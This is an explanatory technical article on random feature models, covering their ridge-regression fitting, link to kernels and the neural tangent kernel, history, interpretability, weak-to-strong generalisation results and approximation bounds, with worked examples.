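# Random feature models: how interpretable they are and how close they come to fully trained neural networks

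## What is a random feature model, and how is it fitted?

A random feature model is a neural network with one hidden layer whose weights are chosen at random and never change. Each hidden unit multiplies the input numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, by its weights, adds them up and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The model then multiplies each hidden unit's value by an output weight and adds the results to make a prediction. Fitting the model to data changes only these output weights, whereas training an ordinary neural network adjusts the weights of every layer.

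Engineers use random feature models because they are quick to fit. Theorists like them because fixing the hidden layer leaves only a linear regression, one of the best understood procedures in statistics. It is less clear whether this also makes the models interpretable, and how much accuracy they lose compared with fully trained networks.

### The model and its ridge solution

For an input x with d coordinates, the model is

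f(x) = a₁ s(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂ s(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_N s(w_N·x + b_N).

Here s is the activation function, such as a cosine or the rectified linear unit (ReLU), s(t) = max(0, t). Each wᵢ is a vector of d numbers that sets the direction in which the feature varies, and bᵢ shifts the feature along that direction. The modeler chooses a probability distribution, very often a Gaussian for the wᵢ, draws N pairs (wᵢ, bᵢ) from it once, and keeps them fixed, so the output weights aᵢ are the only unknowns. The function f can be nonlinear in x, but it is linear in the aᵢ.

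Suppose there are n training examples, inputs xⱼ with known answers yⱼ. Compute all N features on all n inputs and store the values in a matrix Z with n rows and N columns. Ridge regression looks for the vector a that makes ‖Za − y‖² + λ‖a‖² as small as possible. The first term is the squared error on the training data, and the second charges for large weights at a price λ that the user sets. Setting the gradient to zero gives the answer outright:

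a = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy.

Gallicchio and Scardapane (2020), in *Deep Randomized Neural Networks*, point out that there is exactly one minimiser for any positive λ. Finding it takes one linear solve with an N-by-N matrix. They also give an equivalent form, a = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, which uses an n-by-n matrix instead and so takes less computation when there are more features (N) than examples (n).

Some versions drop the penalty. In *Extreme learning machine*, Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006) use the pseudoinverse of Z to find the least-squares solution with the smallest weights. They proved that if there are as many features as examples and the activation function is infinitely differentiable, Z is invertible with probability one, so the model fits every training point exactly. The theorem can't cover the ReLU, because a ReLU feature can be zero on every example, which gives Z a column of zeros and makes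 it non-invertible.

A fully trained network can have the same formula, but the wᵢ and bᵢ are now unknowns too. For images of 28 by 28 pixels (d = 784) and N = 1,000 hidden units, the random feature model has 1,000 numbers to fit and the fully trained network has 786,000. The error is no longer a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the unknowns, and no formula gives its minimum. The network is instead trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the error changes with each weight and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. Huang and colleagues complained that small steps make this slow, that large ones make it diverge, and that it can get stuck in a poor local minimum. The last complaint now looks weaker. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, observe that gradient methods seem to bring real networks close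 to the global optimum despite the non-convexity, for reasons that remain partly conjectural. So the case for freezing the hidden layer rests more on speed and provable behaviour than on any failure of full training to fit the data.

### A worked example

Take three data points, (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which lie on the V-shaped curve |x − 1|. Suppose first that the draw produces the ReLU features max(0, x), max(0, 1 − x) and max(0, x − 1), and set λ to zero. At x = 0 the target is 1 and only max(0, 1 − x) is nonzero. It equals 1, so its weight must be 1. At x = 1 the target is 0 and only max(0, x) is nonzero, so its weight must be 0. At x = 2 the target is 1 and max(0, x − 1) equals 1. Since max(0, x) has zero weight and max(0, 1 − x) is zero there, the weight of max(0, x − 1) must also be 1. The fitted function is max(0, 1 − x) + max(0, x − 1), which equals |x − 1| for every x.

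Suppose a less lucky draw gives the features max(0, x), max(0, x + 1) and max(0, x − 0.5). These bend at 0, −1 and 0.5, but none bends at 1, where the target turns. The three equations in three unknowns still have a solution, with weights −4, 1 and 4.

| x | Target | max(0, x) | max(0, x + 1) | max(0, x − 0.5) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 (not in the data) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
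| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The training error is zero, but the prediction at x = 0.5 is off by 1. The fitted function falls along the line 1 − 3x from 0 to 0.5, the only point where it can bend, and then rises along x − 1. The weights are also large. Their squares add up to 33, compared with 2 for the lucky draw. With a ridge penalty, the weights would be smaller, but the function would fit the data points less closely.

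A fully trained network could move the bend from 0.5 to 1 and, with weights −2, 1 and 2, match the target everywhere from 0 to 2. The three data points alone don't require this move, because the error on them is already zero. If we add a fourth measurement, (0.5, 0.5), the lowest total squared error the frozen features can reach is 2/7, with weights −18/7, 1 and 2, while moving the bend brings the error to zero. The random feature model can only improve its fit by drawing more features, some of which may bend near 1. On a line this takes few extra features, but in a space of many dimensions it can take a very large number, because a feature needs the right direction as well as the right shift.

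### Kernels, and what happens with infinitely many features

If one puts the n-by-n form of the ridge solution back into f, the features enter the prediction only through products of their values at pairs of inputs. For two inputs x and x′ the quantity that counts is the average

k_N(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ s(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) s(wᵢ·x′ + bᵢ),

where the factor 1/N merely rescales λ. The pairs (wᵢ, bᵢ) are independent draws from one distribution, so by the law of large numbers this average settles down as N grows, and its limit is the expected product

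k(x, x′) = E[s(w·x + b) s(w·x′ + b)].

*Additive function approximation in the brain* (Harris, 2019) gives this limit for a general activation function. The limit is a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and behaves mathematically like an inner product. Kernel methods start from such a function without specifying features. In kernel ridge regression, for example, the prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, f(x) = Σⱼ cⱼ k(xⱼ, x). The coefficients are c = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where K is the n-by-n matrix of similarities among the training inputs. A random feature model fitted by ridge regression does the same calculation with k_N in place of k.

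Every kernel k has a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions it can represent with finite norm. This space contains all finite sums Σⱼ cⱼ k(xⱼ, x), for any choice of points xⱼ, with squared norm Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), as well as the limits of sequences that converge in this norm. The norm can also be expressed in terms of features. If we write f as an average of features, each multiplied by a coefficient a(w, b), the squared norm of f is the smallest possible average of a(w, b)² among all the ways of writing f like this. A function that depends heavily on features the distribution rarely produces therefore has a large norm. The ridge penalty is the version of this squared norm for finitely many features.

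The distribution of the weights thus determines, before the model is fitted to any data, which functions are easy to represent. Harris gives a clear example. If each hidden unit depends on only one coordinate of the input, the space contains only sums of one-variable functions, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d). No number of random features can then produce the product x₁x₂.

The standard example is random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, introduced. One version uses √2 cos(w·x + b), with w from a Gaussian and b uniform between 0 and 2π. The product of two such features is

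2 cos(w·x + b) cos(w·x′ + b) = cos(w·(x − x′)) + cos(w·(x + x′) + 2b).

Averaging over b removes the last term, because a cosine averages to zero over full periods. Averaging the other term over a standard Gaussian w gives the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), which is about 0.61 for inputs at distance 1 and about 0.01 for inputs at distance 3. The same method works for every continuous kernel that depends only on the difference x − x′. Bochner's theorem shows that such a kernel is the Fourier transform of a non-negative measure, so one can compute that measure, scale it to a probability distribution, and draw w from it. For example, drawing the coordinates of w from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces very high frequencies, gives the more sharply peaked Laplacian kernel.

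Rahimi and Recht used random features to make kernel methods faster. For n examples and N random features, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) report in *Random Features for Kernel Approximation* that exact kernel ridge regression takes on the order of n³ operations and stores n² numbers, while the random feature version takes nN² operations and stores nN numbers. With 100,000 examples and 1,000 features, that means roughly ten thousand times fewer operations, and under one gigabyte of memory instead of the 80 gigabytes needed for the full table of similarities between examples.

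Early tests supported this, but they also showed that the choice of random map matters. On Adult, a classification task with 32,000 examples, ridge regression on 500 Fourier features took 9 seconds and misclassified 14.9% of test cases. An exact support vector machine, the leading kernel classifier of the time, took 7 minutes and misclassified 15.1%. On the much larger Forest Cover dataset, 5,000 Fourier features gave an error of 11.6%, while the exact machine reached 2.2% after 44 hours. Rahimi and Recht matched that 2.2% in 25 minutes with a different random map, which divides the input space with randomly shifted grids and records the cell in which each point falls. Like the Fourier map, it is drawn without using the data.

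The word "random" also covers methods that use the training data to construct features. Liu and colleagues classify random Fourier features as data-independent and contrast them with Nyström methods, which typically pick some training points x̃ᵢ and use the similarities k(x̃ᵢ, x) as features. This places the features where the data are, an advantage that features drawn independently of the data lack. Exact kernel methods involve no sampling and correspond to infinitely many random features. A good score for an exact kernel or for features sampled from the data is therefore weak evidence about a model with a thousand features drawn independently of the data.

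### The neural tangent kernel is a different kernel

Another kernel turns up constantly in the theory of neural networks, and it is easy to confuse with the one above. The neural tangent kernel comes from linearising a network around its random starting weights. Write θ for all the weights of the network together and θ₀ for their starting values. For small changes, the network's output is approximately

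f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀)·∇f(x; θ₀),

where ∇f collects the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. This is again a linear model with fixed features, and the features are now those derivatives. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the derivative vectors at two inputs.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari calculate the derivatives for a network with one hidden layer. The derivative with respect to an output weight aᵢ is s(wᵢ·x), which is a random feature. The derivative with respect to the hidden weights wᵢ is aᵢ s′(wᵢ·x) x, a vector with d entries. The neural tangent kernel is therefore the random feature kernel plus a second term that accounts for changes in the hidden weights. With d = 784 and N = 1,000, the tangent model has 784,000 features in addition to the 1,000 random ones.

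This restores only to first order what the random feature model gave up. In the worked example, the derivative of the feature max(0, x − 0.5) with respect to its shift is a step, 0 to the left of 0.5 and 1 to the right. The tangent model can add a multiple of that step and change the slope at 0.5, but it cannot move the break to 1. In some cases it can be proved that the weights of a real network barely move during training, and the tangent model then approximates the network well. When the weights do move far, the network changes its hidden functions to suit the task, which is called feature learning, and neither kernel describes the resulting network.

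### One idea under several names

Fixed random hidden weights are as old as neural networks. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described a machine with a retina of sensory points and a set of association units, each wired to randomly placed points on the retina. A unit fires when the sum of its excitatory and inhibitory inputs reaches a threshold. The wiring stays fixed, and learning changes only the "value" of each unit, meaning how strongly its impulses count. In the notation above, the wiring is w, the threshold sets b, s is a step function and the values act as the output weights. The learning rules were cruder than ridge regression. In the simplest one, an active unit gains a fixed amount of value with each impulse, and the rule doesn't minimise an error. Rosenblatt's motive seems similar to the one for studying random feature models today. He conceded that the perceptron was an incomplete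 model of the brain but called it "at least, an analyzable model" (Rosenblatt, 1962).

The idea came back around 1990 in several forms. David Broomhead and David Lowe used radial basis functions, which are bumps around fixed centres that could be chosen at random. Yoh-Han Pao and colleagues proposed the random vector functional link network, which has random hidden units and direct links from the inputs to the output.

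Rahimi and Recht instead came to random features from kernel methods, and a year after introducing random Fourier features they stopped requiring the features to approximate a kernel. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008) describes a procedure that works with any bounded feature function and any distribution over its parameters, and fits the output weights by convex optimisation. They compared it with AdaBoost, which selects each feature to suit the data. Both methods used decision stumps, which check whether one input coordinate exceeds a threshold. The random version needed more stumps to reach a similar accuracy, but trained between ten and a thousand times faster.

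Huang and colleagues gave the name "extreme learning machine" to a network with random hidden units and output weights computed with a pseudoinverse. Wang and Wan (2008), in *Comments on "The Extreme Learning Machine"*, called the name unnecessary, arguing that the network differed from the random vector functional link network only in lacking direct links. Huang (2015), in *What are Extreme Learning Machines?*, replied that the earlier networks lacked a proof that fully random hidden units suffice, and that the extreme learning machine covers a much wider class, including units that are themselves small networks. Huang also lists random kitchen sinks among its variants. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook page *Random Feature Methods in Machine Learning* (2021), traces the idea back to Pao's group and judges their network highly similar to random features, "if not in fact formally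 identical".

For the basic model with one hidden layer, the algebra supports Wang and Wan. Direct links add d columns to Z that hold the raw inputs, and the output bias in some versions adds a column of ones. The ridge formula stays the same. The added linear and constant terms can improve a fit, but neither would have produced a bend at 1 in the worked example.

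## Is a random feature model interpretable, or only easier to analyse?

People who call random feature models interpretable mean at least three things. Some mean that they understand the training procedure and know what it will return. Others mean that they can use theorems to predict the model's behaviour, such as the size of its error. In lending or medicine, the word usually means that a person can explain why the model gave a particular answer for an applicant or patient. Freezing the hidden layer makes training easy to understand and behaviour much easier to predict, but it does almost nothing to explain individual predictions.

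Authors sometimes conflate these meanings. In *Expanding the Scope of Random Feature Models*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Saha recommends the models for sensitive uses such as medicine because theory can bound their errors. Saha calls the diffusion random feature model, an image generator built from random feature models, interpretable for the same reason. A doctor could use an error bound to judge how far off the model's output may be, but not to find out which symptom led to a diagnosis.

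### What freezing does for training

The ridge objective ‖Za − y‖² + λ‖a‖² is convex in the output weights a. If two choices of a give the functions f and g, the weights halfway between them give the average of f and g, and the squared error of that average is never larger than the average of the two squared errors. Any local minimum is therefore also a global minimum. The penalty adds upward curvature in every direction, so there is only one minimum.

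A fully trained network loses this property even in tiny cases. For example, two ReLU units can compute |x − 1| as max(0, 1 − x) + max(0, x − 1). Swapping the units changes the weights but not the function, so both settings fit the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1) perfectly. Halfway between the two settings, the hidden weights −1 and 1 average to zero, and so do the biases. Both units then output zero for every input, and the squared error rises from 0 to 2. These two minima give the same function, but other minima can give different ones. Explaining why training produced a particular network therefore requires knowing the starting weights, the step size and the order of the data, whereas for a random feature model the features, the data and λ are enough.

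The closed form even provides a kind of explanation. The fitted weights are linear in the training answers, so every prediction is too, and one can calculate how much each training answer contributed to it. In the worked example with three points, the lucky draw's prediction at x = 0.5 is the average of the answers at 0 and 1. The unlucky draw's prediction is 1.5 times the answer at 1 minus half the answer at 2. This extends the line through those two points back to 0.5 and ignores the answer at 0, which is just as close as the one at 1. That fully explains the bad prediction of −0.5. With 100,000 training examples, though, the explanation has 100,000 entries, and it shows which examples mattered but not which properties of the input did.

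### What theory can predict: weak teachers and strong students

Frozen features also let us calculate how the model will learn. The kernel of the features has eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the input space, and each has an eigenvalue ψ that measures how strongly the features express it. Suppose a model with very many features starts from zero output weights and follows gradient descent in tiny steps. After time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of each pattern in the training answers, independently of the others. At t = 3, it has learned 95% of a pattern with ψ = 1 but only 3% of a pattern with ψ = 0.01. In a fully trained network, the hidden functions change during training, so the kernel and its eigenvalues change too, and the formula no longer holds.

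A puzzle about language models shows how useful this is. Collin Burns and colleagues reported that a strong model, such as GPT-4, can learn a task from the answers of a weak one, such as GPT-2, and end up clearly better at it than the weak model. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. It is surprising because one would expect the strong model to learn the weak model's mistakes too.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that weak-to-strong generalization needs neither a large language model nor pretraining. Their teacher is a random feature model with few features, trained on enough correct answers that only its size limits its accuracy. The student has many more features but is trained only on the teacher's answers. Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error can fall to about the teacher's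 error raised to the power 1.49 with ReLU features, and to about its square in a simpler linear version. Constants aside, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of about 0.001 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

The student can outperform the teacher because it learns some patterns faster than others. Suppose the target consists of broad, smooth patterns with large eigenvalues. The teacher gets these nearly right. Its mistakes come from having too few random features, and they lie mostly in finer patterns with small eigenvalues. The student learns the smooth patterns first, so if training stops then, it has copied what the teacher got right and little of what it got wrong. Early stopping is essential because a student trained for long enough also copies the mistakes and ends with the teacher's error.

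Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, worked out the timing for ReLU features and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and found that the student can reach the square of the teacher's error with ReLU features too. When the target is a single wave pattern of degree 2 and the teacher has d³ features, the teacher's error shrinks like 1/d and the student's like 1/d². The student needs a time of roughly d³ to learn the target, while the teacher's mistakes lie mainly in patterns of degree 4 and above, which take d⁵ or longer to learn. Training can stop between these times, which differ by a factor of several hundred in 28 dimensions, the largest case they simulated. The simulations matched the predicted curves closely, but the derivation relies on the unproved assumption that ReLU features behave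 like Gaussian ones in the relevant averages, and it treats the student as infinitely wide.

The theory also sets limits on this effect. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error can't fall below about three quarters of the square of the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.9, the student's is therefore at least about 0.6. The student also can't recover what the teacher can't represent. Oliveira and Paquette give an example in which the teacher again has d³ features and the target has a small degree-4 component, about 1/d of the total. The teacher misses nearly all of that component, so no stopping time lets the student improve on the teacher by more than a constant factor.

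These proofs don't establish that GPT-4 outdoes GPT-2 for the same reason, because they hold the internal features fixed, and fine-tuning a language model can change them. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves the effect for a student that learns its own features, a two-layer convolutional network, but the proof has to assume that the data mix easier and harder signals with noise unrelated to the label. The advantage of random features seems to be that theorems about them tend to need fewer assumptions and cover broader cases than theorems about trained networks.

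### Why single predictions stay opaque

A model with 1,000 random Fourier features, applied to images of 784 pixels, predicts with a sum of 1,000 terms aᵢ cos(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). Even the largest terms don't point to particular parts of the image, because each wᵢ gives a random weight to all 784 pixels. They don't stand for concepts either, because wᵢ and bᵢ were drawn without regard to the task. A second draw would give different features and output weights but, with enough features, nearly the same predictions.

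The terms also cancel one another. In the unlucky draw of the worked example, the prediction at x = 2 is −8 + 3 + 6 = 1, and it makes little sense to attribute the 1 to any one of the three features. A linear model with one coefficient per input is easier to read because its terms at least refer to things the user can name. One can calculate how a random feature model's prediction would respond to a small change in a single pixel, but that works equally well for a fully trained network.

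Researchers can predict a random network accurately and still misinterpret it. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) gives an example from agents that play Atari games. Three convolutional layers with frozen random weights process the screen, and only the later layers learn. Norton derived a formula for the offset of the random layers' output, meaning how far its centre lies from zero relative to its spread. The formula, which doesn't require drawing any weights, predicted the median offset to within 25% in all 44 conditions. Norton had earlier measured a game's complexity by counting the units in the next layer that still respond to any input after training, but that interpretation turned out to be unsupported. Subtracting the average screen in Pong raised the count from between 3 and 6 out of 64 to between 59 and 63, although the game was the same.

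### Relevance weights for the inputs

Several methods change the model so that its parts refer to something a person can recognise. One of the simplest is to give each input variable a weight. *RFFNet* (Otto and Izbicki, 2022) multiplies each input xⱼ by a weight θⱼ before computing the random features. Each feature becomes cos(w₁θ₁x₁ + … + w_dθ_dx_d + b), where w and b are frozen and specific to that feature, and all features share the same θ. Training adjusts θ together with the output weights. If θⱼ reaches zero, xⱼ has no effect on the predictions, and if θⱼ is large, the predictions can vary quickly with xⱼ.

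Otto and Izbicki tested this on simulated data in which only some inputs matter, and the multipliers were largest for exactly those inputs. On one of these problems, their method's squared error was 1.9, against 4.1 for the best competing method, exact kernel ridge regression, which treats all inputs alike. In real data on particle collisions, the variables that physicists had constructed to pick out Higgs bosons had the largest multipliers.

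Because the multipliers sit inside the cosine, fitting them is not a convex problem and has no closed-form solution, so the result can depend on where the optimiser starts. On the dataset "compact", RFFNet had a squared error of 9.8, compared with 35.3 for exact kernel ridge regression. But on "powerplant" its error was 29.8, compared with 15.6 for the exact kernel, 15.1 for a Nyström method with features sampled from the data, and 17.0 for Fastfood, a fast variant of random features drawn without the data. Otto and Izbicki suspect that the small number of inputs kept RFFNet from converging to a better solution. All methods ran with default settings, so tuning might change the ranking. Otto and Izbicki also argue that one should trust the multipliers only as far as the model predicts well, which would make those for "powerplant" doubtful.

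Even good multipliers explain only part of a prediction. A physicist can learn from them that a variable matters, but not whether its value in a particular collision counted for or against a Higgs boson.

### One function per variable

*Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2024) gets closer to a full explanation by restricting the form of the model. Its GP-NAM predicts with a constant plus a sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d), where each function combines about 100 random Fourier features of a single variable. With only one variable, the random frequencies can be replaced by evenly spaced quantiles of the Gaussian, which approximate the kernel slightly better. The hidden layer stays frozen, so fitting is still convex, and repeated runs on the same features give the same curves.

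Each fⱼ can be plotted as a curve, so the user never has to look at the cosines. A prediction for one person breaks down into one contribution per variable, which the user reads off the curves at that person's values. In a lending dataset with five inputs, the curve for the ratio of debt to income shows that the risk of default is consistently lower up to about 20%, then climbs. A loan officer could use this as an explanation of the model, but it doesn't establish that debt causes the defaults.

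Zhang and colleagues compared GP-NAM with a plain linear model and with two methods that are hard to interpret, boosted decision trees and a fully trained network. On the credit datasets FICO and LCD, they measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Dataset and measure | Linear model | GP-NAM | Boosted trees | Fully trained network |
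|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikeshare, error (lower is better) | 145.9 | 99.6 | 50.0 | 44.2 |
| California housing, error (lower is better) | 0.735 | 0.559 | 0.443 | 0.504 |
| FICO, AUC (higher is better) | 0.791 | 0.804 | 0.793 | 0.794 |
| LCD, AUC (higher is better) | 0.946 | 0.952 | 0.957 | 0.959 |

On the credit data, the readable model loses little or no accuracy. On bicycle rentals, its error is more than twice that of the trained network. The larger error comes from the additive form, which rules out interactions, as in Harris's example. The effect of the hour on rentals presumably depends on whether people are going to work that day. Random features don't seem to be the cause, because an additive model that trains a deep network for each variable also scored 99.6 on Bikeshare. Zhang and colleagues describe an extension with functions of two variables. With 12 inputs, it would add as many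 as 66 surfaces to the 12 curves, making the model less readable.

### Keeping only a few features

Other methods are designed to shorten the sum. In the sparse random feature expansion of Abolfazl Hashemi and colleagues, each random wᵢ has only a few nonzero entries, so each feature depends on, say, two or three of the inputs. The fit then penalises the absolute size of the output weights, which drives many of them to zero. HARFE (hard-ridge random feature expansion), which Saha developed with Hayden Schaeffer and Giang Tran, removes terms directly by alternating between improving a ridge fit and keeping only a fixed number of the largest weights.

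If the surviving features involve only inputs 3 and 7, the user learns that the prediction depends only on those two inputs and can plot their joint effect. Saha reports errors better than or comparable to other well-known methods, so on suitable problems the method may lose no accuracy. But it assumes that the target is a sum of functions of a few variables each, and can't represent one that depends on many inputs jointly. HARFE's hard cut also makes the fitting problem non-convex, unlike the penalty on absolute weights.

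In *Random Feature Pruning for Multi-Class Classification*, Omidi, Seyfe and Valaee (2026) measured how many random features are dispensable on 107 time-series datasets. They started from the 9,996 features of MINIROCKET, a method that slides short filters along a series and records how often the result exceeds a threshold. MINIROCKET takes these thresholds from the training data, so its features aren't fully independent of the data.

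The pruning algorithm first fits a ridge regression on all the features and ranks each feature by its largest output weight for any class. It then refits the model with different numbers of top-ranked features to find the point where the training error stops falling steeply. Finally, it scores each remaining feature by how much its average differs between classes relative to its variation within them, and drops features that score below half the mean score. On average 802 features remained, a reduction of 92%. Accuracy fell from 86% to 85%, and predictions took 6% of the original time. On the five datasets with twelve classes, accuracy fell from 72% to 70%.

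So most of the random features were redundant. But a sum of 802 terms is still far too long for anyone to follow, and Omidi and colleagues wanted smaller, faster models rather than explanations. Pruning helps a reader understand the model only if few features remain and each means something by itself. The sparse expansions are designed to ensure this by limiting the inputs each feature depends on.

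### Automatic labels fit random networks too

Another option is to leave the model unrestricted and have a second AI system describe its parts. Researchers already do this with large language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores such descriptions receive depend on the network having learned anything. They took Pythia models, which are transformers (the usual architecture for language models) with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained network with several random versions of it. One version had every weight redrawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words and word fragments, and had only the other weights redrawn.

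On each network they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. A language model then described an item from texts that activate it, and used the description to predict where the item was and wasn't active. The score measures how well it predicted this. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped. A control in which every word received fresh noise as its embedding scored close to chance, so the test doesn't score every network alike.

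The score seems to reflect largely structure already in the text. A random network with fixed embeddings still gives the same word a similar representation each time, and an item that is active on one word is easy to describe. In one random network, for instance, an item was active on the word "small". A high score is therefore evidence that a description fits the item's activity, but not that the network learned the concept or uses it to compute anything. The same caution would apply to neat labels for the hidden units of a random feature model, which might describe the data more than the model.

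Heap and colleagues found some differences between trained and random transformers, and they don't conclude that the two are alike inside or that sparse autoencoders find nothing real. The random networks scored relatively low in the smaller models, and earlier work on single-layer transformers had found that the scores separated trained from random networks. In the larger models, the two differed in how widely each item's activity spread over different words. This spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks, where some items covered many words and still had accurate descriptions. Most items in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth, and those that covered more words tended to have less accurate descriptions.

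## How many random features and training examples are needed?

A random feature model can be inaccurate because it has too few features or too few training examples. With too few features, no choice of output weights brings the model close to the target function. Good weights may exist when examples are scarce, but there isn't enough data to find them. We can study the first problem on its own by assuming that the whole target function is known.

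### The basic theorem and its proof

In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, Rahimi and Recht consider target functions of the form

f(x) = ∫ α(w) φ(x; w) dw, where |α(w)| ≤ C p(w) for every w.

Here φ(x; w) is a feature with values between −1 and 1, w denotes all its random parameters, and p is the probability density from which the modeler draws them. The condition limits how much the target can rely on features that are rarely drawn. For example, if high frequencies are rare under p, the target can contain only small amounts of them.

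The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over N independent draws, some set of output weights, none larger than C/N, gives a root-mean-square error of at most (C/√N)(1 + √(2 ln(1/δ))). For δ = 0.01, the factor in brackets is about 4.

The proof writes down suitable weights. Draw w₁, …, w_N from p and let βᵢ = α(wᵢ)/p(wᵢ), which lies between −C and C. The expected value of βᵢφ(x; wᵢ) is

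∫ p(w) [α(w)/p(w)] φ(x; w) dw = f(x),

so each draw gives an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate of the target. The average of the N estimates is a random feature model with output weights βᵢ/N. At any input x it averages N independent numbers with mean f(x) and size at most C, so its variance is at most C²/N. Averaging over the inputs gives an expected squared error of at most C²/N, and the square root is C/√N. The factor that depends on δ covers unlucky draws. Replacing one draw moves the average by at most 2C/N, so the error seldom strays far above its expected value.

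These weights can't be used in practice, because computing them requires α and therefore the target. The proof shows only that good weights exist, and it covers one target at a time. A single draw of N features is not guaranteed to suit every function in the class at once.

Freezing the hidden layer doesn't worsen the rate, since older theorems about networks with freely chosen hidden units also give 1/√N. But it can make the constant enormous, because p is fixed in advance, whereas the older proofs that sample units at random use a distribution built around the target.

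### Where the dimension hides

The bound C/√N depends on the number of inputs d only through C. For example, the features cos(w·x), with w drawn from a standard Gaussian, correspond to the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2). If the target is a bump of the same width, exp(−‖x‖²/2), it equals the average of cos(w·x) over w, so α equals p and C = 1. A hundred features then give an expected error of at most 0.1 for any d.

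A target twice as wide, exp(−‖x‖²/8), has frequencies closer to zero than the ones the modeler draws, and the ratio α/p is 2^d at w = 0. With one input, C is 2 and the bound is 400 features. With ten inputs, C is 1,024 and the bound is about 100 million features.

Much of that increase comes from using the largest value of the ratio. The variance in the proof depends only on the average squared ratio, which here equals the squared norm of the target in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. For the wide bump, this average is about 1.51^d, so 6,200 features are enough with ten inputs. With 50 inputs, the number rises to 95 billion, even though the target is smoother than the kernel. If the bump is half as wide as the kernel, the average is infinite for any number of inputs, and the proof gives no bound.

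### What universal approximation guarantees

Random features can still approximate the narrow bump, though no rate is known. Neufeld and Schmocker (2023), in *Universal Approximation Property of Banach Space-Valued Random Feature Models*, prove that random feature models can come arbitrarily close to any function in a wide range of spaces, including spaces where the derivatives must match too. The proof requires the weights and biases to be drawn from a distribution that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every possible weight and bias. The activation function also can't be a polynomial, because adding more cubics, for example, never produces a polynomial of degree above three. Harris's hidden units don't meet the condition on the distribution, because each depends on only one coordinate and so never points in a diagonal direction.

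The result builds on the corresponding theorem for trained networks. Some network with well-chosen hidden weights approximates the target, and random draws will eventually land close to each of those weights. This can take very many draws as the dimension grows, because the probability that a random direction lies within 30 degrees of a given one falls from 1/6 in two dimensions to about 1/3,500 in ten.

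On unbounded domains, Neufeld and Schmocker give less weight to errors far from the origin. Without this weighting, the guarantee can fail. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) shows this with three horizontal strips that start at x₁ = 0 and extend infinitely to the right. One class fills the heights from 1 to 2 and from −2 to −1, and the other fills the heights from −½ to ½. A random ReLU network of any fixed depth and width has zero probability of separating the two classes. With one hidden layer, this is because a random direction is never exactly vertical, so far enough to the right each unit is either off at all these heights or on at all of them. At any fixed x₁ that far out, the network's output is linear in height, so it can't be positive at 1.5 and −1.5 but negative at 0. A trained network can avoid the problem by making its units depend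 on height alone.

Liu and Yang also show that two random ReLU layers with trained output weights separate the classes with high probability if each class consists of finitely many convex pieces and a geometric condition rules out cases like the strips. The required width grows at most linearly with the dimension of the space spanned by the differences between opposing pieces, which can be much smaller than d. But other factors in the width can grow exponentially, for instance when the pieces lie far from the origin compared with the gap between them.

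### Drawing more useful features

For functions inside the kernel's space, the error often falls faster than 1/√N. *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions* (Bach, 2015) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of features needed for a given error, and these bounds depend only on the kernel's eigenvalues. The eigenvalues measure how strongly the features express each pattern over the input space.

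The lower bound comes from counting dimensions. Sums of N fixed features span a space of at most N dimensions, so for any features chosen before the target is known, some function of norm 1 has a squared error of at least the eigenvalue μ_{N+1}. Bach proves that random draws from a suitable distribution match this limit up to logarithmic factors. Reducing the squared error to about λ takes little more than one feature for every eigenvalue above λ.

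How much this saves depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. For a squared error of 0.0001, the basic theorem requires 10,000 features when C = 1. If each eigenvalue is half the one before, which is the kind of decay the Gaussian kernel has on a line, only 13 exceed 0.0001. For kernels whose space consists of functions of d variables with s square-integrable derivatives, the m-th eigenvalue falls like m^(−2s/d). Constants aside, 100 features are then enough if s = d. Such a kernel exists only if s is greater than d/2, which means more than 392 derivatives for images with 784 pixels. When s is just above d/2, the number of features needed is again nearly 10,000.

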